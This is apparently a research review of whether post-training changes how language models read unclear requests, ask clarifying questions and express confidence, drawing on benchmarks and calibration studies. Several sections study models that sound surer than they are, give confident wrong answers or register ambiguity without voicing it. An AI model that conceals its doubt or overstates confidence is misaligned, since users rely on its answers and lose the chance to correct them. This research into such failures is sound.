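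Yu and colleagues also repeated the test of yes-or-no implicatures on newer base models. The three OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, about as well as most of OpenAI's tuned models in 2022. Memorization may explain some of this performance, since the exchanges had been public for years. Still, the scores suggest that much of the ability comes from pretraining, and that the large gap in 2022 was partly due to some base models being weaker than others. They also fit the view, described by Lambert, that post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do.

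#### Could the judge have preferred the style of tuned models?

A GPT model wrote ALTPRAG's references and another judged the answers, so a model could gain points by writing like a GPT model. In one published comparison, a nervous skydiver's instructor tells him, "Don't worry, we've double-checked it. You're in safe hands." The SFT version of a Llama model explained that this reassures the skydiver about his parachute. The DPO version gave the same explanation at greater length and added that the reply sounds professional. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version because it covered both points, but both versions correctly explained that the instructor was reassuring him.

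Preference training can reinforce such a match directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the preference data for the later Olmo 3 chat models included pairs that a GPT model had judged. This doesn't establish what data ALTPRAG's models were trained on, but a model trained towards one GPT model's preferences has an advantage when another GPT model grades its answers.

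As precautions, Yu and colleagues gave base models a prompt designed to draw out assistant-like answers and told the judge to ignore format. Two trained annotators also rated 150 single explanations and 150 pairs. Their scores for single explanations correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.65 to 0.85, and agreement on the pairs was reasonably good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56 to 0.73). So the judge was not simply responding to something that people don't see. But people may also like longer, more polished explanations, and their ratings don't remove any bias in the references. GPT-4o, not a real speaker, supplied both the remarks in ALTPRAG and the intentions behind them.

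### Newer tests that do not rely on a judge of style

One way around the problem is to compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) does this with stories in which one character moves an object and another may or may not see it happen. The model has to predict where the second character will look for the object. Keeping track of what someone else knows is part of judging common ground, and the paper examines whether post-training encourages it, much as the rewards of cooperation do in people.

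Across 17 models and 192 versions of the stories, instruction-tuned models did better than base models. The estimated effect was 0.33 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 0.07 to 0.57), or about 1.4 times the odds of a right answer. This advantage is much smaller than one might expect from the win rates in ALTPRAG, although the tasks differ too.

Some of the right answers may also have come from a crude association with the word "thinks". When a question used it about a character, models did better if the character was mistaken and worse if the character was right, as though the word signalled a false belief. This association appeared during pretraining. Instruction tuning weakened it, but further training for reasoning strengthened it.

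Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found a clearer decline. Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. The team recorded which reading models chose at successive stages of training. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning reduced the share of "not all" readings from 75.6% to 39.7%. In Tülu-3, DPO reduced it from 46.2% to 14.1%. Neither reading is simply wrong, but post-training moved these models away from the one people usually adopt.

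Reasoning before answering had a similar effect in most of the models tested. Turning it on in Qwen3-8B, without changing the weights, lowered the share of "not all" readings by 28.2 percentage points. It had the opposite effect in DeepSeek-V4. Cutting the reasoning short showed that models often favoured "not all" early on and abandoned it later.

The same reasoning improved inferences that depend on the situation. In Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. "Send Alex the draft" is more like these cases than like "some", because the right reading depends on who the user knows and what they have been working on. So Kou and colleagues' results weaken the pragmatic account less than the fall in "not all" readings might suggest, but they rule out the broad claim that post-training makes models read speakers more as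 people do.

### Explaining an intention and acting on it

ALTPRAG gives the model two replies and prompts it to explain what the speaker intended. A user who writes "Send Alex the draft" doesn't ask for that explanation, so the assistant has to recognize on its own that it needs to infer something. A model might explain intentions very well when asked and still fail to take them into account when it answers a request.

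*DRInQ* (2026), a benchmark of implied meanings in varied contexts, suggests that small models can make inferences that they don't make unprompted. Better prompts raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%, while larger models gained little or nothing. One of the prompts told models to consider the literal question, then the context, then what the speaker probably intended. Even with the prompts, the models stayed below the average human annotator.

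Some evidence shows that post-training improves how models handle a person's goal. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often a model's advice neglects what the user was trying to achieve. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate fell from 35.2% in the base model to 24.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.6% after DPO. Part of the first drop came from questions where the base model often continued the text instead of answering. The second drop is harder to explain this way. On questions that combined a practical constraint with signs of distress, the failure rate was 52.3% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 13.8% after DPO.

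*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. In this paper, "intent" means the reason behind a question. Someone who asks "Should I quit my job?" may want help weighing the options or working out why they are unhappy. Each question came with a description of the user's situation, and a Qwen model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against a list of points that mattered to that user.

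The team took base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and gave all six further reinforcement learning. They trained each model to write down the user's likely intents and then answer, and rewarded it for answers that suited the user. An appendix to the paper reports that the instruction-tuned versions ended up ahead by about 2% on average. That would be a small lead, and the paper's main results do not bear it out:

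| Model | Told to infer the intent, base | Told to infer the intent, tuned | After the new training, base | After the new training, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.419 | 0.398 | 0.457 | 0.450 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.541 | 0.538 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.546 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.595 |

Before the new training, when the team told the models to infer the intent and then answer, the base version did slightly better than the instruction-tuned version in all three pairs. After the new training, the tuned version was ahead only for Gemma, and other results in the same paper give Gemma's base version 0.585, which would put the base version ahead. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to have given these models no advantage in using what they inferred.

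The new training is itself a form of post-training, and on average it beat the strongest alternative method by about 7.5%. Post-training can therefore teach a model to act on a user's intent if developers reward it for doing so. To keep descriptions concise, Amirizaniani and colleagues also deducted points when the list of possible intents grew beyond a set length. A penalty like this could also discourage a model from mentioning less likely readings, so the same reward might improve a model's best guess while hiding some of its uncertainty.

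### Tests with one right reading do not measure doubt

Ruis and colleagues score a model only on which reading it finds more probable, so in Juan's case a model that gives "no" a 51% probability gets the same mark as one that gives it 99%. The pragmatic and overconfidence accounts differ on how large the gap between the two readings should be, which this test doesn't measure.

Better accuracy is therefore compatible with any of the accounts. It makes it less likely that post-training has damaged inference in general, but the overconfidence account could be true without such damage.

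The choice of test items makes matters worse, because researchers tend to drop unclear ones. They need items on which people agree so that they can score answers as right or wrong. ALTPRAG kept only items that three annotators approved. Ruis and colleagues objected to this practice in an earlier benchmark and kept exchanges that its contributors had discarded as ambiguous. Some of their human participants' "errors" came from exchanges with several possible interpretations. A good listener might hesitate over these exchanges, but each still had a single correct label. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, still uses this format, and each of its items has two opposite answers, usually yes and no.

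When an item is unclear, this kind of scoring favours models that commit to one reading. Suppose 60 users in 100 would mean a request one way and 40 the other. A model that always chooses the more common reading will be right 60 times in 100, while one that chooses each reading as often as users mean it will be right 52 times (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A model that always points out the ambiguity will score zero if only the two readings count as answers, even though a user with a confidential draft to send might prefer that model to the other two.

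AmbiBench comes closer to measuring doubt, since its early examples fit two tasks equally well and an ideal learner can only guess until later ones show which is meant. But models have to answer X or Y, so a score of 50% could come from a model that was evenly split between them or from one that was confident every time and wrong half the time. It can also be hard to know when people would be in doubt. When Tamkin and colleagues withheld the category that mattered, people scored about 50% on most tasks, as expected, but 100% when the category was negation, even though nothing in the instructions favoured that reading. The team suggest that the presence or absence of "not" stands out to people.

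*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) asked three chat models and a group of people to follow instructions that were sometimes incomplete, and to report how certain they were. When the speaker was Pragmatic Pia, whose omissions could be filled in from context, the models chose the expected reading between 88.8% and 98% of the time. Despite this accuracy, the models, like the people, reported less certainty about incomplete instructions than about complete ones. They were less certain still when the speaker was Literal Lisa, with whom the natural reading was often wrong. Claude chose that reading in 92.4% of cases with either speaker, so its choices did not reveal this difference in certainty. The study tested only chat models that had already been post-trained, so it can't show whether post-training made their certainty a better or worse guide to what the speaker meant.

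## Does post-training make models ask less and sound surer?

Researchers have looked for three effects of post-training that would support the overconfidence account: fewer questions, surer wording and probabilities more concentrated on one reading. Given the request "Send Alex the draft", the model might ask "Which Alex?" less often after post-training. It might write "Sent to Alex" where it previously wrote "I assume you mean Alex from work", or the probability it assigns to Alex from work might rise from 60% to 95%.

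These changes need not go together. If a model stops asking but its estimate that it has the right reading stays at 60%, its uncertainty no longer shows but remains until the estimate itself changes. Studies of clarifying questions look at exchanges in which a speaker's meaning may be in doubt. Nearly all the studies of wording and probabilities use exam or trivia questions, so they measure uncertainty about facts and bear less directly on unclear requests.

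### Why rating single replies discourages questions

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that chat models rarely ask because of how developers collect preferences. In standard preference training, a rater sees a conversation up to the user's latest message and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next turn. For example, if the message is "Send Alex the draft", one candidate might report sending it to the colleague, while another might ask "Alex from work, or your cousin?"

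1. The rater compares a finished job with a question that has achieved nothing yet.
2. The benefit of the question would come in the assistant's following turn, when the draft would go to the right Alex whichever one the user meant. The rater never sees that turn, because the conversation stops at the candidates.
3. The rater will therefore tend to choose the finished job, especially if it fits the reading the rater had in mind.
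4. The developer trains the model towards the chosen reply, which makes questions less likely in general, including where they would have been worth the user's time.

A rater who didn't write the request may not have either Alex in mind, and then a wrong guess costs them nothing.

Combining several raters' judgments by majority vote can add to the problem. Suppose five people compare the finished job with the clarifying question, and three of them would have meant the colleague. The finished job satisfies those three and wins by three votes to two. But if the raters could answer the question and see what the assistant did next, the question would give all five what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues warn that keeping only the majority's choice can produce systems that cater to a single accepted response.

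Automatic scoring can have a similar effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' observation that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A clarifying question would also score zero if the scoring program looked only for the final answer.

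### Evidence from human conversations

The best-known evidence that preference training affects how often models ask questions comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The team took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote its own version from the same conversation history. GPT-4 then labelled the messages that asked a clarifying question, asked a follow-up question, or simply acknowledged what the other person had said. The team calls these "grounding acts" because people use them to establish common ground.

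On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. Even people rarely asked clarifying questions, doing so in 3.05% of their messages in emotional support, 3.77% in English lessons and 0.28% in appeals for donations. GPT-3.5 asked them in 0.57% of its messages in the lessons and never in the other two settings.

Most of the 77.5% gap has little to do with unclear meaning. A follow-up such as "Are you happy about the new position?" asks for more information after the listener has already understood the speaker. The team also sampled 160 places where a person had used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 had not. Among the cases they could classify, 43.94% lacked an acknowledgement that would have shown empathy, and only 7.58% lacked a question to resolve a specific ambiguity.

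#### What changed during preference training

GPT-3.5 had already been through post-training, so comparing it with people can't show which stage of training was responsible. Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained their own chat model from the base model Mistral 7B, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They saved ten versions during each stage and had each one write the supporter's messages in the emotional support conversations. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each version's grounding acts matched those of the human supporters.

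Agreement showed no clear trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell over the course of DPO. The correlations between DPO training steps and agreement were −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

These correlations concern whether the model asked in the same places as people, which is different from how often it asked. The frequencies give a less tidy picture:

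| Share of messages with | People | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question | 3.05% | 0.47% | 0.93% |
| A follow-up question | 27.87% | 20.03% | 15.99% |
| An acknowledgement | 12.89% | 12.08% | 19.11% |

The DPO model asked slightly more clarifying questions than the SFT model, but the conversations were so short that the difference is at most about ten questions against five, well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that the model's questions matched people's less and less well and that it asked fewer follow-up questions, but it does not show that preference training reduced clarifying questions.

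Shaikh and colleagues found a clearer drop in frequency in a set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. On average, the three grounding acts became 12.1% less frequent after DPO and 7.0% less frequent after PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Agreement with people fell by about 40% in both cases. These averages combine all three acts, so they also don't show how clarifying questions alone changed.

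The preference data more directly support the idea that training penalises questions. In UltraFeedback, the dataset that Shaikh and colleagues used for DPO, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. But the count includes every kind of question, even offers such as "Would you like to know more?" Answers with questions may also have been worse in other ways. And because a model made the judgments in UltraFeedback, human raters might have chosen differently.

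The team also told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when something was ambiguous. The share of its messages with a clarifying question rose from zero to 1.16%, and the share with a follow-up question nearly quadrupled, to 42.32%. But its clarifying questions coincided with people's slightly less often than chance would predict. If GPT-3.5 had been concealing well-founded doubts, one might expect it to ask in the right places once told to ask. This is weak evidence against the concealed-doubt form, because it rests on about a dozen questions from an early model, and a model could reasonably be in doubt where a human supporter was not.

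### What happens when raters see the next turn

If the problem is that raters never see what a clarifying question leads to, showing them should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with "double-turn" preferences, which judge a question by the answer that follows it. They took real search queries for which annotators had supplied one or more answers, and treated each answer as what a different user wanted. When the model asked a clarifying question, a simulated user replied based on the answer they wanted, and a second model then gave a final answer. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues scored direct answers the same way and let them win ties, so the model gained nothing by asking a question that made no difference.

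In the first comparison, the models either always answered directly or always asked. The table gives their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reward a system both for covering the answers users wanted and for avoiding wrong ones:

| Base model | Answers directly | Asks, after SFT | Asks, after single-turn preferences | Asks, after double-turn preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
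| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn preferences came from a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. Double-turn preferences improved all three by at least 5 points over supervised fine-tuning. Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor guide to which clarifying question will be useful. The comparison doesn't show whether such ratings discourage asking, because every model in the last three columns had to ask.

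In a second comparison, the models could choose whether to ask. After supervised fine-tuning, they asked about 12%, 40% and 43% of the time, in the order of the table. After DPO with double-turn preferences, they asked 56%, 57% and 61% of the time, and their F1 scores rose by 1 to 4 points. So preference training can make models ask much more if the comparisons take into account what a question achieves. This counts against the idea that preference training inevitably makes models commit to one reading, and suggests that its effect depends heavily on what raters compare. Zhang and colleagues did not include a model that could choose whether to ask and had learned from single-turn preferences, which they would have needed to test their explanation fully.

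The models also did not become much better at telling when a request was ambiguous. The Llama 2 model's choice between asking and answering matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, while asking at random at the same rate would have matched them 52.1% of the time. A separate classifier reached 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask led to slightly worse final answers.

Asking also improved results on queries that the annotators considered unambiguous, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. The improvement may instead have come from hints given by the simulated users, who knew the answer they wanted. The team discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without naming it. Real users often don't know the answer, so they couldn't give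 such hints.

### Surer wording

A model can also leave doubt out of the wording of its answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work by Zhou and colleagues that attributes this partly to pretraining text and partly to preference training, because people prefer answers that sound certain. Reward models may share this preference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Training a model to score well with such reward models would remove phrases like "I think" from both right and wrong answers.

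Rathi and colleagues measured how often chat models are wrong when they sound certain. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama chat models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages, with a prompt that contained examples of both certain and uncertain answers. When the models used their strongest expressions of certainty, GPT-4o was wrong 15.22% of the time, the larger Llama model 39.15%, and the smaller one 49.04%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but the strength of the Llama models' wording was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

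The study did not include base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the problem. It does show that wording depends on more than confidence. GPT-4o used strong expressions in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, while most of its Japanese answers contained a weak expression such as "I think". These differences broadly match how speakers of those languages express themselves.

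Confident wording matters more if users act on it. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants the start of an AI system's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants often relied on confidently worded answers in every language. When an answer expressed doubt, they were more likely to rely on it in Japanese than in English.

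The earlier research on which this experiment builds found that people rely on plain answers, with no statement of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. This matters more for silent commitment than the experiment's own result, because chat models rarely mention their confidence unless prompted to. A user may be less inclined to check "Sent to Alex" than "I'm certain you meant Alex from work", which raises the possibility of another Alex.

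#### Preference models also favour vague answers

Preference training may also reward qualities other than confidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one respect, such as length, jargon or vagueness. They call an answer vague if it makes many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. An example would be "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" rather than an explanation of how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes.

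Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three chat models acting as judges, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers. Both kinds of model chose the vague answer more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. The researchers suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

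This is compatible with a preference for certainty, because an answer can be both vague and confident. A confident generality doesn't draw attention to the chance of a mistake, as a hedge does, and any mistake in it is harder to find than one in a specific claim.

The bias towards vagueness could even make a model less likely to commit to one reading. If a user asks what to buy Alex for his birthday, general advice about choosing a thoughtful present would suit both the colleague and the cousin, so the model would not have to choose between them. But the user would get less useful advice and still wouldn't learn that the request was unclear.

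The evidence for such an effect on chat models is indirect, because Bharadwaj and colleagues studied the models that score answers, not chat models before and after training on those scores. Their vagueness test also used only questions about research on language processing, where people have good reason to want details.

### Narrower probabilities on factual questions

A model's wording may be misleading even when its probabilities are well calibrated, so calibration needs a separate test. In a much-cited result, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse.

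Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with six newer open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They read off the probability that the model gave to each of the four options, sorted these probabilities into ten bands, and compared the average confidence in each band with how often the options in it were correct. The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE):

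ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in band m, and N is the total. The measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. The table gives all results in percentage points, with the tuned models using their normal chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
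| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated, a combination that better scores on tests of inference cannot rule out.

The chat format explains only a small part of the change. Without it, instruction tuning raised calibration error by 13.1 points on average, and adding it contributed another 2.7. Models also gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The study did not test whether models have a similar bias toward their own readings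 of a request. If they do, it would be unwise to ask a model whether it is sure which Alex the user meant after it has already chosen one.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 trivia questions to five pairs of base and tuned models and counted the answers that were both confident and wrong. They called an answer confident if its words had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, and the tuned models each gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times across the five pairs.

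Part of the increase comes from the tuned models being confident more often, including when they were right. A fairer test is the share of confident answers that were wrong. Calculated from the published counts, this was 3% to 4% for the base models and 11% to 26% for the tuned ones. At 95% confidence, about 5% of answers should be wrong, so the base models' confidence was about as reliable as it should be, while the tuned models were overconfident.

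The size of the effect is uncertain. For Qwen3 8B, the paper reports a 35-fold increase in one set of results and a 10-fold increase in another, though both seem to come from the same comparison. In the main test, the base models' prompts also included worked examples that the tuned models' prompts lacked. When Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same prompts as their base versions, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

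Measuring confidence by repeating a request has a weakness, because a tuned model can give the same wrong answer every time. Huang and colleagues repeated the question ten times for each confident error by a tuned model, and for 68.4% of the errors the model gave the same false answer every time. Differences in meaning between repeated answers helped to tell right answers from wrong ones in base models, but did little better than chance in tuned models. If this also holds for readings of an unclear request, a chat model that chooses the colleague ten times out of ten may still have poor grounds for that choice.

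#### Results that complicate the picture

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also make models too confident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B, trained this way and tested on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose during training, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that calibration error can also fall after further training, in tests of three methods on a Qwen3 chat model. Reinforcement learning and DPO both reduced calibration error slightly, because the model's accuracy rose closer to its existing confidence. But its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones after reinforcement learning, and was worse after DPO. Additional supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, restored good calibration. Post-training can therefore repair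 calibration as well as damage it, but a lower calibration error doesn't always mean that a model has become better at recognising its mistakes.

The confidence that recent chat models state can be quite informative. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to give a confidence score with each answer to 99 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Claude. Calibration errors were about 3 and 5 points, respectively.

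These figures rest on only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Claude, and without base models for comparison, they don't show how post-training affected either model. They do make it hard to argue that chat models in general have lost all ability to recognize when they might be wrong about facts. Meyer and colleagues also had to correct several cases in which the scoring program had marked a right answer wrong, which makes a confident right answer look like overconfidence. Ambiguous questions could have the same effect if a model answered one reading correctly but was scored against the answer to another.

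### Collapsed choices in random sampling

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied an even simpler task. They told models to choose between options at random with stated probabilities, for instance option A 70% of the time and option B 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. They measured the difference between the stated probabilities p and the observed frequencies q as

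distance = ½ × Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

A distance of 0 is a perfect match. A model that always chose A in the example would have a distance of 0.3.

Averaged over five such tasks, the distance was greater for the tuned version of each model than for its base version, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. Post-training mostly worsened an existing weakness. The base models' average distances were already about 0.2, and all three failed both of the harder tasks, which had five options with unequal probabilities. On one task, the tuned version of Llama did better than the base version.

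The gap also appears without preference training, as in Mistral, whose developer describes its tuning as supervised fine-tuning alone. In OLMo-2, whose developer has released the model at every stage, the gap grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. More training does not always widen the gap, since a version of Qwen2.5 with additional pretraining on code did slightly better than the original base model.

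GPT-4o was much more accurate when asked to describe the probabilities than when asked to act on them. Its average distance was 0.52 when it had to make one choice at a time and 0.03 when it wrote out the whole distribution at once. But the prompt had already stated the probabilities, so the model only needed to repeat them. Jang and colleagues' test with opinion surveys is more informative because GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered. Its direct estimate had a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it played 100 different respondents and the team added up their answers.

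A model's repeated choices can therefore vary much less than the probabilities it states when asked would suggest. For example, a chat model might assume every time that the user meant the colleague, yet put the chance that the user meant the cousin at 30% when asked. That would resemble concealed doubt, though Jang and colleagues did not test unclear requests.

Always choosing the most likely option is a mistake in their task, where the user wants variety, but it gives the fewest wrong guesses when the user means one particular Alex. The collapse is therefore a problem for an assistant mainly if it also affects whether the assistant asks.

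### From facts to readings

None of these calibration or sampling studies measured the probability a model assigned to each reading of a request before and after post-training. If confidence in readings grew as confidence in facts did, models could commit when they should ask. Suppose asking takes half a minute and a mistake wastes five minutes. Committing then makes sense only if the chance of error is 10% or less. A model that is right about Alex 80% of the time should ask, but it will commit if tuning has raised its confidence from 80% to 93% without making it more accurate. This 13-point rise matches the average increase in calibration error that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning, but it is unknown whether that increase would carry over from exam questions to readings of requests.

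Zhang and colleagues provide a hint that base models' probabilities contain useful information about meaning. They used GPT-4 to write clarifying questions for training, each designed to tell apart several possible answers to a query. Those answers came from human annotators in one version and from repeatedly sampling the base version of Llama 2 in the other. After double-turn training, models trained on the Llama 2 version did slightly better than those trained on the annotators' version, by 2.4 points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Gemma. The experiment did not separate two reasons a base model's answers can vary: the query has several readings, or the model lacks the facts. But if post-training narrows the range of answers, it may remove some of the information a model needs to recognise when to ask a question.

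## Does a model register the doubt that its answer leaves out?

When a chat model sends the draft to the colleague without comment, it may have registered a doubt and left it out, or it may have registered none. Counting questions and confident phrases can't distinguish these cases, so several teams have looked for the doubt more directly. Some asked models whether a request was ambiguous, some trained probes on internal activations, and one asked models how likely the speaker was to have meant each possible object.

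### What it takes to hide a doubt

For the concealed-doubt form of the overconfidence account to be true of a reply, four things have to hold:

- The model represents the doubt. Its internal state carries a substantial chance that the user means the cousin.
- The representation is active while the model answers. If the doubt arises only when someone asks whether "Alex" is ambiguous, the model had nothing to hide when it sent the draft.
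- The doubt would change the answer if nothing blocked it. Given the freedom to ask, the model would ask where its doubt is large and get on with the job where it is small.
- Training is what blocks it. The same doubt would influence the model's replies more before post-training than after.

A model can also register a doubt and leave it out for good reasons. The doubt may be too small to justify a question, which is consistent with the pragmatic account. Or the prompt may have told the model to answer directly, in which case the omission results from the instruction and may have little to do with training.

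### Spotting ambiguity on request

The case that models conceal doubt rests largely on *Knowing but Not Showing*, which compares how ten chat models handled the same questions in two tasks. In one task they had to answer each question directly, and in the other they had to judge whether it was ambiguous. The 1,000 questions came from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that annotators have labeled as ambiguous (575 in this sample) or unambiguous (425). Six of the models were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two were from the Claude 3.5 family and two were from the Qwen2.5 family. All ten were at least a generation old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

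In the answering task, seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 86%. Seven models asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9%, but it also asked on 5.4% of the unambiguous questions, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted its requests.

In the judgment task, every model except GPT-4 called between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous. On its own, this looks like knowledge that the answers left out. But seven of the ten models also called about half or more of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. A fairer measure subtracts these false alarms:

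margin over guessing = share of ambiguous questions called ambiguous − share of unambiguous questions called ambiguous

A model that guessed would have a margin of about 0 however often it chose "ambiguous", and a perfect judge would have a margin of 100. The published accuracies give these results, in percentage points:

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Unambiguous questions called ambiguous | Margin over guessing |
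|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 |

The average margin is 12.5 points. On a test with equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, that would mean about 56 right answers in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten, would get 62. GPT-4o had the highest hit rate, but it also called 65% of a set of rewritten questions ambiguous, though each was meant to have a single reading. Annotators can overlook a reading, so some of these apparent false alarms may be correct and the true margins somewhat larger. Even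 so, most of these models detect ambiguity much less reliably than their hit rates suggest.

A model may also correctly call a question ambiguous for the wrong reason. When the models did so correctly, they cited names that refer to more than one thing more often than people did, and unclear scope much less often. For example, a model might flag a question about fighting in the First World War because of a name in it, while the annotators were unsure whether the user meant a continent, a front or a single battle.

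The strongest sign of a gap between recognition and behaviour comes from a variant in which the models also received retrieved Wikipedia passages. The models generally became better at telling which questions were ambiguous, with the average margin rising to 20.6 points and nine of the ten models improving. Yet the rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous items fell for eight models and rose for none. The researchers suggest that a supporting passage acts as a cue that the question is answerable.

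An appendix reports another run with a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4.1 answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly in that run, compared with 53.2% in the ordinary one. In the judgment task, it had called 75.5% of these questions ambiguous. If it had declined to answer all of those, its accuracy could not have exceeded 24.5%. If the label describes the instruction, permission to decline did little to make the model act on its own judgments of ambiguity.

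The paper's explanation is that training rewards answers, so models learn not to mention ambiguity they detect. But the paper did not compare base models or stages of training, so this remains a hypothesis. The instruction to answer directly also gave the models a reason not to ask for clarification.

### Looking for a second reading and noticing one

The prompt for the judgment task defines ambiguity, mentions questions that could refer to different entities or time periods, and asks for a list of interpretations. An ordinary question does not prompt the model to look for alternatives. Similarly, someone who has just sent the draft to the colleague will readily agree, if asked, that "Alex" could have meant the cousin. Their agreement is weak evidence that they had been hiding a doubt, since they may have thought of the cousin only when asked.

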